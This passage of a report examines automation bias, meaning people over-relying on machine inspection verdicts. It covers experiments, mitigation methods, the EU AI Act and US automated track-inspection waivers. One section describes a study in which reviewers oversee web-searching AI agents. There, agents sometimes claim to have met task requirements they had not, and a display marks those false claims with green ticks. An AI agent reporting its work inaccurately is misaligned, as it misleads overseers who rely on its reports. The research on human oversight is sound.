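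The experiment also gives an estimate of how often a person finds defects that a machine has missed, which was 42 percent. This figure is needed for the cost model, but few trials provide it. With 42 percent instead of 70 percent in the earlier cost example, a 10-minute check becomes worthwhile when a miss costs about $9,000, up from about $5,400.

No group inspected the images without the machine's report. The trainees might have missed the same defects without it, so the misses don't prove automation bias. Bertović relied on research in other fields to link the misses to automation bias.

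Screen recordings of 44 trainees give some support to the idea that they relied on the report. The instructions required them to zoom in on and measure every defect, but only 57 percent zoomed in on all of them and 39 percent measured all of them. Trainees who left two or three misses uncorrected had zoomed in less often than those who left one or none. Part of this link arises because a trainee who discovered an unlisted defect would then zoom in to measure it. Even so, the difference was large, and people relying on the report would be expected to skip required steps.

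Telling trainees how reliable the software was made no clear difference. Half had read that its results were "almost always correct" and the rest that they were "not always correct", but both groups rated its performance similarly after using it. The two descriptions are similar, and everyone then saw the same report with the same errors. A firmer or more specific claim could have had an effect.

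Trainees who were less inclined to take risks accepted more of the false alarms and wrong sizes, 2.4 out of four compared with 1.7 among those more inclined to take risks. Accepting a reported defect can feel like the safe choice, since the worst result is an unnecessary repair. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many of the machine's misses they accepted.

In another experiment, Bertović had people check a report that they believed came from another inspector. They found more defects and raised fewer false alarms than the supposed inspector had, whether or not they had read that the inspector was very experienced. Bertović thinks the participants may have worked harder to make up for the inspector's poor performance. People might not work as hard when checking a very accurate report, whether it came from a person or a machine.

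### When the machine marks the wrong place

Many inspection programs mark the place where they detect a defect. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested the effect of such marks in two experiments, each with 30 volunteers from a university's pool. Participants looked for damaged bars in pictures of a chocolate mould holding 81 bars. A simulated AI system first labelled the mould faulty or okay, and participants then had up to five seconds to examine the picture and decide. In half of the trials with AI, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the system labelled the mould faulty.

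Two-thirds of the moulds had a fault. The system's verdict was right on 80 percent of moulds. It missed a fault on 10 percent and raised a false alarm on the other 10 percent. The correct verdicts include 10 percent of all moulds where the system rightly reported a fault but put the box on an intact bar. The table gives the results of the second experiment, in which all the faults were hard to see.

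| Mould and machine output | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box | Time with verdict only | Time with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Faulty, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Faulty, passed as okay | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Sound, passed as okay | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |
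| Sound, false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |

A correctly placed box almost eliminated missed faults, but a misplaced one nearly doubled them. People shown a misplaced box saw that the marked bar was intact and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this explanation. People spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould with a misplaced box, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and looked at the real fault in 54 percent of cases instead of 75 percent.

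Müller and colleagues found little sign of overreliance, since people often rejected the machine's verdict when the marked bar looked intact. But the verdict they rejected was correct, and they rejected it because they had relied on the box to choose where to look. This still counts as automation bias, even though they disagreed with the machine.

Misplaced boxes made people miss far more faults without clearly making them faster, because they spent time examining the box instead of searching the mould. This doesn't look like speed-driven automation bias. The five-second limit may have made the problem worse by leaving less time to search after checking a misplaced box, but the experiment did not vary the limit.

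Boxes can reduce the total number of missed faults even if many are misplaced. In the second experiment, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. For faulty moulds that the machine reported, boxes would therefore reduce errors overall if more than about 45 percent of the boxes were in the right place. This assumes people would keep trusting boxes that were often wrong, which is doubtful.

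In the first experiment, people made about as many errors with the verdict alone as they did without any machine output, and fewer with boxes. This comparison covers all moulds together, so it does not show whether people missed more faults than usual when the machine wrongly passed a mould. The second experiment had no rounds without machine output.

False alarms did little harm, probably because any irregularity in the chocolate counted as a fault and people could quickly see that the marked bar had none. A box around a dark stain on concrete could mislead an inspector much more easily, because the inspector also has to decide whether the dark mark is a crack. Müller and colleagues note that false alarms did more harm in earlier studies with more cluttered images.

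A medical experiment offers better evidence that a machine can make trained people miss more. Bertović describes a 2004 comparison in which experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with or without marks from detection software. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 11 and missed nine. Readers with the software found fewer of the wrongly marked and unmarked cancers than those without it. The two groups' figures come from separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain part of the result.

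### From the trials to daily inspection

Researchers often have to invent the defects or the machine's errors, because nobody knows how many defects a real part contains. Bertović points out that the only way to be certain is to cut the part open, which destroys it. In the experiment with another inspector's report, Bertović meant to include nine errors but later found 13. Printed cracks and simulated chocolate faults avoid this problem, but they make the task simpler than real inspection.

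The trials also make defects far too common. In the second chocolate experiment, the boxes cut the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, or about a third, mostly by saving time on faulty moulds. If the times for each kind of item stayed the same, the boxes would save only about 6 percent in the earlier batch of 1,000 items with ten defects, because people would spend nearly all their time on sound items that the machine had passed. To go faster than that, inspectors would have to search the passed items less.

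Rare defects may lead inspectors to check too little, since people tend to do so when most checks find nothing, as in the 2016 experiments. These trials therefore probably understate how much people come to depend on a reliable machine over months of work. Müller and colleagues raise this possibility but also cite evidence that people keep checking even when faults are extremely rare.

Measured inspection times can also mislead. Bertović recounts that highly experienced inspectors in a 2009 study took hours to examine an area they would normally have finished much sooner, because they feared that their superiors would judge them. Once the researchers assured them that the results were anonymous, the inspectors worked closer to their usual speed. Inspectors in a trial at their employer's site could therefore check more carefully than they do on an ordinary day.

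Using students may matter less than it seems when the task is to judge single photographs, because expert blade inspectors were no more accurate than their colleagues. But those colleagues also worked with engines, and none of them had an automated result to assess. An experienced bridge inspector knows where a particular design tends to crack and may notice when software has missed that spot, while a student has little knowledge to check the result against.

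The AI systems in these trials don't show what software can detect in 2026. Bertović wrote the machine's report by hand, and Müller and colleagues simulated theirs. Kim and colleagues used a real model, but it was small and trained on few images. People's responses to errors will probably change more slowly than the software. With a more accurate system, people would have fewer errors to catch but would also get less practice at catching them.

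None of these trials let participants choose between manual and automatic inspection. The researchers decided when people would have a machine's output, and a person always gave the final answer. Participants could choose only how closely to check, as Bertović's trainees did when they skipped some measurements. The trials therefore can't show how often an inspector who distrusts the software would ignore it and search the whole bridge, or how often one who trusts it would send off its report unread.

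## Tests of ways to keep the manual check effective

An inspector who submits the software's report without reading it has still officially done a manual check. Employers and software designers have several ways to make people check properly. Researchers have tested most of them, but seldom on inspectors.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

People who have already formed a view can compare it with the machine's decision. Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing function for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

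In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten choices. A simulated AI system named the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and reasons at once. In others, they had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

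| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced steps led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but people working alone still did much better on the meals where the suggestions were wrong. The three steps did not differ clearly from one another.

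Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forced steps must have lowered accuracy on the meals the AI got right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 percent. When an AI is wrong a quarter of the time, this loss roughly cancels out the gain on the meals it gets wrong. If the same figures held for a machine that is wrong on 1 percent of items, the forced steps would lower overall accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points. They could still be worthwhile if they prevented misses and the extra errors were mostly false alarms.

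Forced steps also take time. In the alien-medicine puzzles, answering first took hurried people about a third longer. A 30-second wait on each of the 974 passed items in the earlier batch would add about eight hours, and it would not help find defects unless inspectors used the time to examine the items. Answering first takes even longer in inspection, because the person has to do the whole search unaided. But it also gives the employer a record of what the person found before seeing the machine's verdict, which the employer can use to estimate how many defects both the person and the machine miss.

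Forcing measures do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding thinking, who may need them most.

Users may not welcome the steps either. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forced designs as more complex. Across all the AI designs, participants who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer that chooses inspection software by asking inspectors which version they prefer could therefore pick the one they perform worst with when the AI is wrong.

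### Training in which the machine fails

Warning people that a machine can fail is easy but has little effect by itself. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6.

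Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2 of them. Few of the inspection trials had such a clean comparison. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges contradicting those instructions were always accurate. Overall, they still did better than students without the aid.

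Overconfidence in the aid can't easily explain these errors. Students estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, but it announced 94 percent. Correcting their estimate would have given them a reason to check less.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people who have been warned that a machine can fail learn more if they also see it fail. Twenty-three engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that reported and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students.

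In the main test, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen misses in training. The groups were small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. When the aid missed another fault later, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second failed to notice it in time, so the first group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had from training. Bridge inspectors may never get the chance to learn this way on the job, because a crack that everyone has missed shows no effects until much later.

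The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of error. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 percent of the students acted on the false diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In a similar 2006 experiment, people who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for unreported faults. Training inspectors to use bridge software would therefore need to include missed cracks as well as false marks and wrong measurements.

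Even thorough checking did not always help. About one in five of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong.

Including failures did not make the training longer, but it increased the work afterwards, because students who had seen misses requested information about a third more often while the aid was reporting no fault. The main test followed the training on the same day, so it does not show whether the habit lasts through months of work with a reliable machine.

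*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiment, in which training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. The review also found the bias in experts and in teams, so assigning a second inspector to the same report may help less than employers hope.

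### Holding people accountable

Accountability increases an inspector's personal loss from a miss. In the earlier cost example, an inspector who expected to lose only $2,000 from a miss would accept every verdict. If the expected loss were above about $4,600, a 5-minute check would be worth the inspector's time.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An inspector who is instead accountable for the number of photographs reviewed per hour has a reason to check less.

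In another test from the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may do both. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so being accountable to an experimenter as well may have added little. The same could be true of experienced bridge inspectors.

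*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from 52 students telling friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but holding students accountable removed the difference. People who see an aid fail this often are regularly reminded to check it, but good inspection software fails too rarely to have that effect.

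Telling inspectors that they will be held accountable costs almost nothing. But if they have to answer for misses and not for false alarms, they are likely to protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, which is expensive.

### Showing the machine's confidence and reasons

If inspectors can see how the software reached a decision, they may notice where it went wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) with 193 people who chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. An automated aid recommended one after adjusting each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility for hazards such as storms. Everyone saw the aid's final scores. Half also saw a chart of the hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the scores, so any hazard it had overlooked was visibly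 missing.

Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the more detailed display, compared with 18.0 with the simpler one. The detailed display also reduced disuse. With the simpler display, people made poorer use of good recommendations when the aid was right 65 percent of the time than when it was right 90 percent. With the detailed display, they did about equally well with either aid.

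However, the extra detail did not help people catch wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65 percent of these with the detailed display and 67 percent with the simpler one. The information that exposed the errors was on the screen, but people may have stopped looking at it closely because the aid was nearly always right. Gegoff and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether people overlooked the information or misunderstood it.

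Explanations had even less effect in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). Online participants moved their own ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was following or chasing it. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half of the participants also saw a written explanation of its choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, though they still did not perform as well as they could have with it. The explanation had little effect on any measure.

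The statement did not help, perhaps because reading it takes attention away from the ships. Gegoff and colleagues used symbols and bars, and suggest that these made decisions faster. Both results fit the maze experiments, in which a highlighted route helped people only when it made checking much easier than solving the maze.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested a statement of the machine's confidence that appeared only when the simulated AI was uncertain. Adding it to the AI's suggestions made no clear difference. Such a warning can't help when the AI gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, because it doesn't appear.

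### Making errors quicker to find

People who review the work of AI agents, like inspectors with a long machine report, have to find mistakes in the record of a task they did not do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 participants. The agent searched the web to answer questions, and its record contained written steps and screenshots.

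In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the record. They caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not evenly balanced between the summaries, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A bridge report that describes the flight path and image processing in detail could reassure an inspector in the same way, without making a missed crack easier to see.

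The researchers then built a display around the list, linking each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. In the third study, participants judged some answers with this display and others with the original record, with about five minutes for each.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
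| Average time when accepting a right answer | 208 s | 211 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small difference in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected with the original record. The new display therefore helped participants find errors faster, but it did not help them find more. With so few participants, a modest improvement or decline could have gone unnoticed.

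The rise in confidence is a concern because confident people have less reason to look again. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. The ticks could have steered attention away from these false claims and towards the requirements marked as unknown, although the study did not test that explanation separately.

The 41 seconds saved are useful to an employer only if inspectors spend some of them on other work that finds defects. If the employer instead shortens the time allowed for each report, inspectors will work faster and feel more confident but miss as many defects as before.

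### Planting known defects

Airports have long tested screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced it, and says officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

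The method addresses the problem that conscientious inspectors almost never find anything. If the employer planted a defect in one of every 50 passed items, and inspectors caught planted and real defects at the same rate, the chance that an inspector's last 20 checks all found nothing would fall from 93 percent in the earlier cost example to about 70 percent. Screeners also learn immediately whether they were right, which they seldom do with real threats.

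Planted defects can also be used to measure performance. Estimating a detection rate of around 70 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted defects, or 4,000 photographs if one in 50 contains a planted defect. Such measurements could show how performance changes during long sessions, a question that the dissertation *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* addresses. EU rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over longer periods.

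A planted defect has to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener who learns to spot the signs of editing will score well on the test without getting better at finding bombs. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) credits the method with raising screeners' attention and motivation, but it studies how realistic the images look and does not compare screeners working with and without them.

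To test the manual check of an automatic verdict, the employer should add a crack to a photograph after the software has passed it. Otherwise the software may mark the crack, and the test won't show whether the inspector would have found it unaided. The planted cracks should resemble those the software tends to miss, since wide, obvious ones would make the check look better than it is.

Checking the extra photographs takes little time, but someone has to remove the planted defects from the record before anyone orders a repair. A mistake would be more serious with physical parts, because a defective turbine blade used as a test could end up in an engine. Frequent planted defects may also make inspectors more likely to reject sound items.

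### Sending only some items to a person

Most software calculates a score for each item before it gives a verdict. An employer can use the scores to send a person only the items with uncertain verdicts, and accept the software's verdicts on the rest.

In the earlier batch, 974 items passed, and four of them were defective. The table assumes that each check takes 10 minutes and that checks find 70 percent of the defects among the items examined.

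| Items that a person checks | Time | Missed defects found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 974 | 162 hours | 2.8 |
| 100 picked at random | 17 hours | 0.3 |
| The 100 least certain, including three of the four defects | 17 hours | 2.1 |
| The 100 least certain, including none of the defects | 17 hours | 0 |

With useful scores, the employer gets three-quarters of the benefit of checking everything in about a tenth of the time. The last row shows the method's weakness, which is that an item never reaches a person if the software is wrong but reports high confidence. This can happen when the item differs from those the software was trained on, for example when a network trained on dry concrete receives photographs of a wet deck. A single mismatch of this kind may let several defects through.

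Sending every high-consequence item to a person, whatever the machine's score, protects against the most serious missed defects. If missing a crack in a main girder would cost $1 million, a 10-minute check is worthwhile if at least about one in 37,000 such girders has a defect that the machine missed. Few suppliers could demonstrate a rate lower than that.

Random checks of the confident verdicts can reveal a widespread failure, but not a rare one. Suppose that after a software update, 2 percent of the items the system confidently passed were defective. About 210 random checks, or 36 hours of work, would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective item. If only one in 874 were defective, as in the third row of the table, the same chance would require about 3,700 checks. An employer can also decide in advance which results will bring back fuller manual inspection. The US railway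 regulator has a similar rule for returning to more frequent manual inspection of track.

The items that reach a person are also likely to be hard for people, so the 70 percent detection rate may be too optimistic. Showing the person the machine's verdict can lower accuracy further. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which a wrong AI result cut the accuracy of radiologists with little or moderate experience from around 80 percent to about 22 percent. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell to 45 percent. The employer could instead reveal the verdict only after the person has answered. This would be far too slow for all 974 items, but for 100 it takes about 17 hours.

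### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or override that output. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that only rates bridge decks may or may not count as high-risk. An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The Act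 sets no minimum time for a check, so the employer decides how long an inspector gets for each photograph.

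## Automatic track inspection on US railways

Unlike the EU AI Act, US railway law sets how often a person must look at the track. Since 2018, the large freight railways have been asking to send inspectors out less often in return for running measuring machines more often. The railways and their regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), make this choice, so the evidence here concerns their decisions and does not measure automation bias in individual inspectors.

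### What the machine measures and what a person sees

A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) is a set of sensors on a moving rail vehicle that measure the position and shape of the rails. It records the gauge (the distance between the rails), the difference in height between them, how quickly that difference changes along the track, and how straight and level the rails run. Software then lists every place where a measurement is outside the legal limits. Older systems need a special car and a crew, but newer ones ride on a locomotive or boxcar in an ordinary train, so they take up no extra time on the line.

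The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, a report to Congress with data up to November 2021, gives the accuracy of these systems as 0.04 inches (1 mm) for gauge and 0.06 inches (1.5 mm) for the height difference between the rails. An inspector on foot with good hand tools might measure to within a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm), but an eighth is more likely. Inspectors also ride in a hi-rail truck, a road vehicle with added rail wheels. They can easily see large deviations from the truck, but they have to get out and measure to be sure of small ones. An automatic system on a heavy vehicle also measures the track under load, when weak track gives way slightly.

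Inspectors look for much more than geometry. They can spot blocked drains, overgrown vegetation, broken rails and damage to turnouts, where one track divides into two. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the freight railways, agrees in *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* that people are best at examining vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the parts of a turnout where one rail crosses another).

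The division is less clear for other defects. Norfolk Southern (2025), one of the largest freight railways, argues that TGMS often detects the effects of rotten ties, broken rails and weak ground because they all shift the rails slightly. The table combines the regulator's and the company's accounts.

| Defect | TGMS | Person | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge slightly too wide | Finds it | Has to stop and measure | – |
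| Damaged turnout | Cannot inspect most of it | Finds it | – |
| Rotten tie | Finds it once the rails have moved | Finds it once decay reaches the surface | X-ray equipment |
| Broken rail | Sometimes finds a change in geometry | Sometimes finds it | Signal system, where there is one |
| Ground washing away | Finds it once the track has begun to sink | Finds visible damage | Special inspection after storms |

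Machines that detect a defect by its effects cannot find it until those effects appear. Other machines find some of the defects that these miss, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) concludes that no combination of available technologies can detect every defect covered by the safety rules.

### How long a defect waits

On busier and faster lines, the rules require a visual inspection twice a week, done manually by a qualified person on foot or in a vehicle. If visits are evenly spaced and a defect can appear at any time, the average time from its appearance to the next visit is half the gap between visits, which is 1.75 days with two visits a week and 3.5 days with one.

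Inspectors also miss defects. If they visit every T days and have a chance p of finding a defect on each visit, finding it takes an average of T·(1/p − 1/2) days from when it appears. The first visit comes after T/2 days on average, and each miss adds another T days. This assumes that missing a defect on one visit doesn't make inspectors more likely to miss it on the next.

| Visits | Average wait if every visit finds the defect | Average wait if each visit has a 50% chance |
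|---|---|---|
| Two a week | 1.75 days | 5.25 days |
| One a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Two a month | 7.6 days | 22.8 days |

On a line with 20 trains a day, cutting inspections from two a week to one would let about 35 more trains run over the average defect before an inspector finds it, or 105 more if each visit finds only half of the defects. The increase may be slightly smaller, because the rules require only one clear day between the two weekly visits. An inspector who comes every Monday and Wednesday leaves gaps of two and five days, so the average defect waits about 2.1 days if the inspector misses nothing.

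A weekly visit could make up for this by being more thorough. To match two visits that each find 50 percent of defects, it would have to find 80 percent. That might be possible if the inspector used the time saved to walk instead of ride. But if each of the two visits found every defect, no weekly inspection could match them. Some defects are hard to see from a truck on any day, and those go undetected much longer than the formula suggests.

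Geometry defects too small for an inspector to notice go undetected until the next run of a track geometry measurement system (TGMS). The average delay is two months with three evenly spaced runs a year, and about 15 days with monthly runs. More TGMS runs therefore catch small geometry defects much sooner, but if inspectors visit less often, other defects, which are now found quickly, will take longer to find.

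A railway can run TGMS as often as it likes and still keep both weekly manual inspections, which is what the track workers' union wants. The argument for cutting manual inspections is that they are expensive, and sometimes dangerous because inspectors work among moving trains.

On single track, a visit also takes up time that trains could use. Norfolk Southern modelled an inspection vehicle travelling at 15 miles per hour and calculated that each trip displaces 1.3 to 3 trains. Cutting visits from eight a month to two would make room for about 8 to 18 more trains a month. In the cost rule, the lost traffic makes each minute of checking cost much more than the inspector's wage. The railway gains the extra traffic, but people living beside the line bear part of the risk.

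### From test programmes to a waiver for every railway

The Federal Railroad Administration approved the first test in September 2018, on lines in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming owned by BNSF, a large freight railway. Five more railways followed. In some phases of each test programme, the railway ran track geometry measurement systems more often and could make fewer visual inspections if it met safety limits.

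| Railway | Length of test | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 28 months | Completed all five |
| Norfolk Southern | 18 months | Completed all three |
| Canadian National | 31 months | Third of four |
| Union Pacific | 29 months | Second of two |
| CSX | 32 months | Second of three |
| Canadian Pacific | 27 months | Second, after dropping a third |

In February 2021, BNSF moved from its test to a waiver, a formal exemption from part of the rules, which covered the test lines and the route from Chicago to Los Angeles. Norfolk Southern asked for a similar waiver, and the FRA refused in 2022. Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections (updated)* reports that the FRA also refused requests from BNSF and Union Pacific to expand their existing programmes. BNSF took the FRA to court, and in 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against the regulator.

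Meanwhile, an advisory group of railways, unions and other interested parties had been trying to agree on new inspection rules since 2019. It met 11 times. Its members agreed that TGMS improves safety, but in October 2023 they concluded that they could not reach consensus on a recommendation. The FRA closed the task in March 2024.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then proposed its own rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), which would require at least three TGMS runs a year on lines with heavy freight, regular passenger trains or hazardous materials. It would not reduce visual inspections, which the FRA said TGMS could not replace. The railways already ran TGMS at least this often, so the costly part was the requirement to repair a defect, or protect trains from it, within one hour of the vehicle passing it. The FRA estimated that meeting this deadline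 would take 94 more workers and that the whole rule would cost about $123 million over ten years.

Under the proposal, someone operating the TGMS or reading its results could not count as the visual inspector on the same vehicle, which would keep the inspector's attention on the track. The railway would also have to give the latest TGMS report to whoever inspected the track next. The report would help that inspector find known trouble spots, but in the chocolate-mould experiment, people searched less elsewhere when a mark was in the wrong place.

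The public comment period ended in December 2024. The FRA was still considering the rule in April 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. That April, Gordon (2025), in *TGMS Waiver Petition*, asked the FRA on the AAR's behalf for a waiver open to all AAR members. On 5 December 2025, the FRA granted a stricter five-year waiver and opened it to any railway that wants to take part.

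### What the tests found

MxV Rail, the AAR's research subsidiary, combined the data from the six tests, and *Comments of Reason Foundation* (Scribner, 2025) reports the main results. Geometry defects found by TGMS fell 92 percent, from 3.08 per 100 miles inspected before the tests to 0.24 during them. Track-related derailments on main track fell from 11 a year to three.

More frequent measurement alone could account for much of the fall in defects. Suppose a railway goes from three TGMS runs a year to three a month and repairs whatever each run finds. Each run then finds only defects formed in the last ten days, instead of the last four months. If defects form as fast as before, each run finds one-twelfth as many, and a rate of 3.08 per 100 miles drops to 0.26. This is only an illustration, since the actual frequencies varied between railways, but it gives nearly the reported result without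 assuming any improvement in how well the track holds its shape.

The fall would still make the railway safer, because trains would run over fewer unrepaired defects. But extra TGMS runs would produce that fall whether or not railroads cut visual inspections.

The fall in derailments from 11 to three is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If each covers a single year, a change this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Track-caused derailments were also falling nationally, from 695 in 2011 to 382 in 2020. Two of the three derailments happened while inspectors were still visiting twice a week, and the third while testing was inactive, so none happened while visits were reduced. Judging how reassuring that is would require knowing how many train-miles ran under reduced visits.

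Inspectors' own findings changed as well.

| Found by visual inspectors | Before the tests | In 2021, during the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry defects | 422 | 238 |
| Other defects | 10,645 | 14,831 |

Before the tests, 96 percent of the defects inspectors found were not geometry defects. Between 60 and 80 percent of these were in turnouts and similar track that TGMS cannot inspect. The industry attributes the 39 percent rise to inspectors having more time to look at such places. That is plausible, but more defects may also have formed, or inspectors may have recorded defects more fully because they were part of a test.

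Norfolk Southern's test is more informative about the effect of fewer visits, because the company reduced the required number substantially. The test covered about 1,042 miles between Norfolk, Virginia, and Portsmouth, Ohio, with at least three TGMS runs a month throughout. The company gives only defect rates, so the counts in the table are approximate and assume exactly three runs a month.

| Phase | Required visual inspections | Miles measured | Defects per 100 miles | Approximate number of defects |
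|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (3 months) | Two a week | 9,400 | 0.11 | 10 |
| II (3 months) | One a week | 9,400 | 0.04 | 4 |
| III (12 months) | Two a month | 37,500 | 0.02 | 8 |

The drop from ten defects to four could easily be chance. The rate fell too much in the final year to be chance, but the cause is uncertain. Over time, the company made fewer visits and also repaired more of the defects that earlier TGMS runs had found. It had no similar stretch of track with the same TGMS runs and two visits a week for comparison. Phases I and II also covered only three months each, and track condition varies with the seasons.

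These counts cover the defects that TGMS is good at finding. The best evidence on other defects comes from the FRA's own inspectors, who examined the same line and found fewer visible defects as the test went on. Their count doesn't depend on how often the company's inspectors went out, so it would probably have risen if visible defects had been accumulating. Norfolk Southern presents this decline as proof that defects of all types decreased. It is a good sign, but it comes from one line over 15 months. The FRA's inspectors also came less often than the company's, and both could have missed a rare, dangerous defect.

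Norfolk Southern also reports that the share of defects found in turnouts and crossings rose from 75 to 81 and then 89 percent. The company attributes this to inspectors having more time to inspect turnouts and crossings. The share would also rise if inspectors found fewer defects on ordinary track because they visited it less often. The company does not give the defect counts needed to distinguish between these explanations.

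No required visual inspection found a broken rail during the 18 months. The signal system detected most of the breaks, and an onboard monitor, a maintenance crew, a welder and a supervisor making an extra inspection found the rest. This supports the company's argument that routine visual inspections are a poor way to find broken rails. But there were few breaks, and for two-thirds of the test the company required only two inspections a month.

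The time people spent on the track fell much less than the number of required visits. Norfolk Southern reports 1,841 hours for Phase I, 1,727 for Phase II and 1,531 for Phase III. If these are averages for equal periods, the total fell by 17 percent while the number of required visits fell by 77 percent. Inspectors evidently used much of the freed time for other track work, including closer inspection of turnouts. The results may not hold for a railway that cuts inspectors when fewer visits are required.

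The pooled results provide even less evidence about reducing visits. In its December 2025 decision, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025) cautions that several of the railways never went below the legal minimum of visual inspections during their tests. CSX never tried to in 32 months. Its data can show what happens when a railway adds TGMS to its usual visits, but not whether the railway can safely make fewer. Under the new waiver, the FRA will likewise not count data from a railway that keeps up its usual visits as evidence for reducing them.

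### The claims on each side

An opinion column in FreightWaves quotes the AAR as saying that automatic inspection has cut geometry defects by 90 percent in some cases. This is close to the pooled fall of 92 percent. The claim is fair if readers understand that it covers only geometry defects, counted per 100 miles measured.

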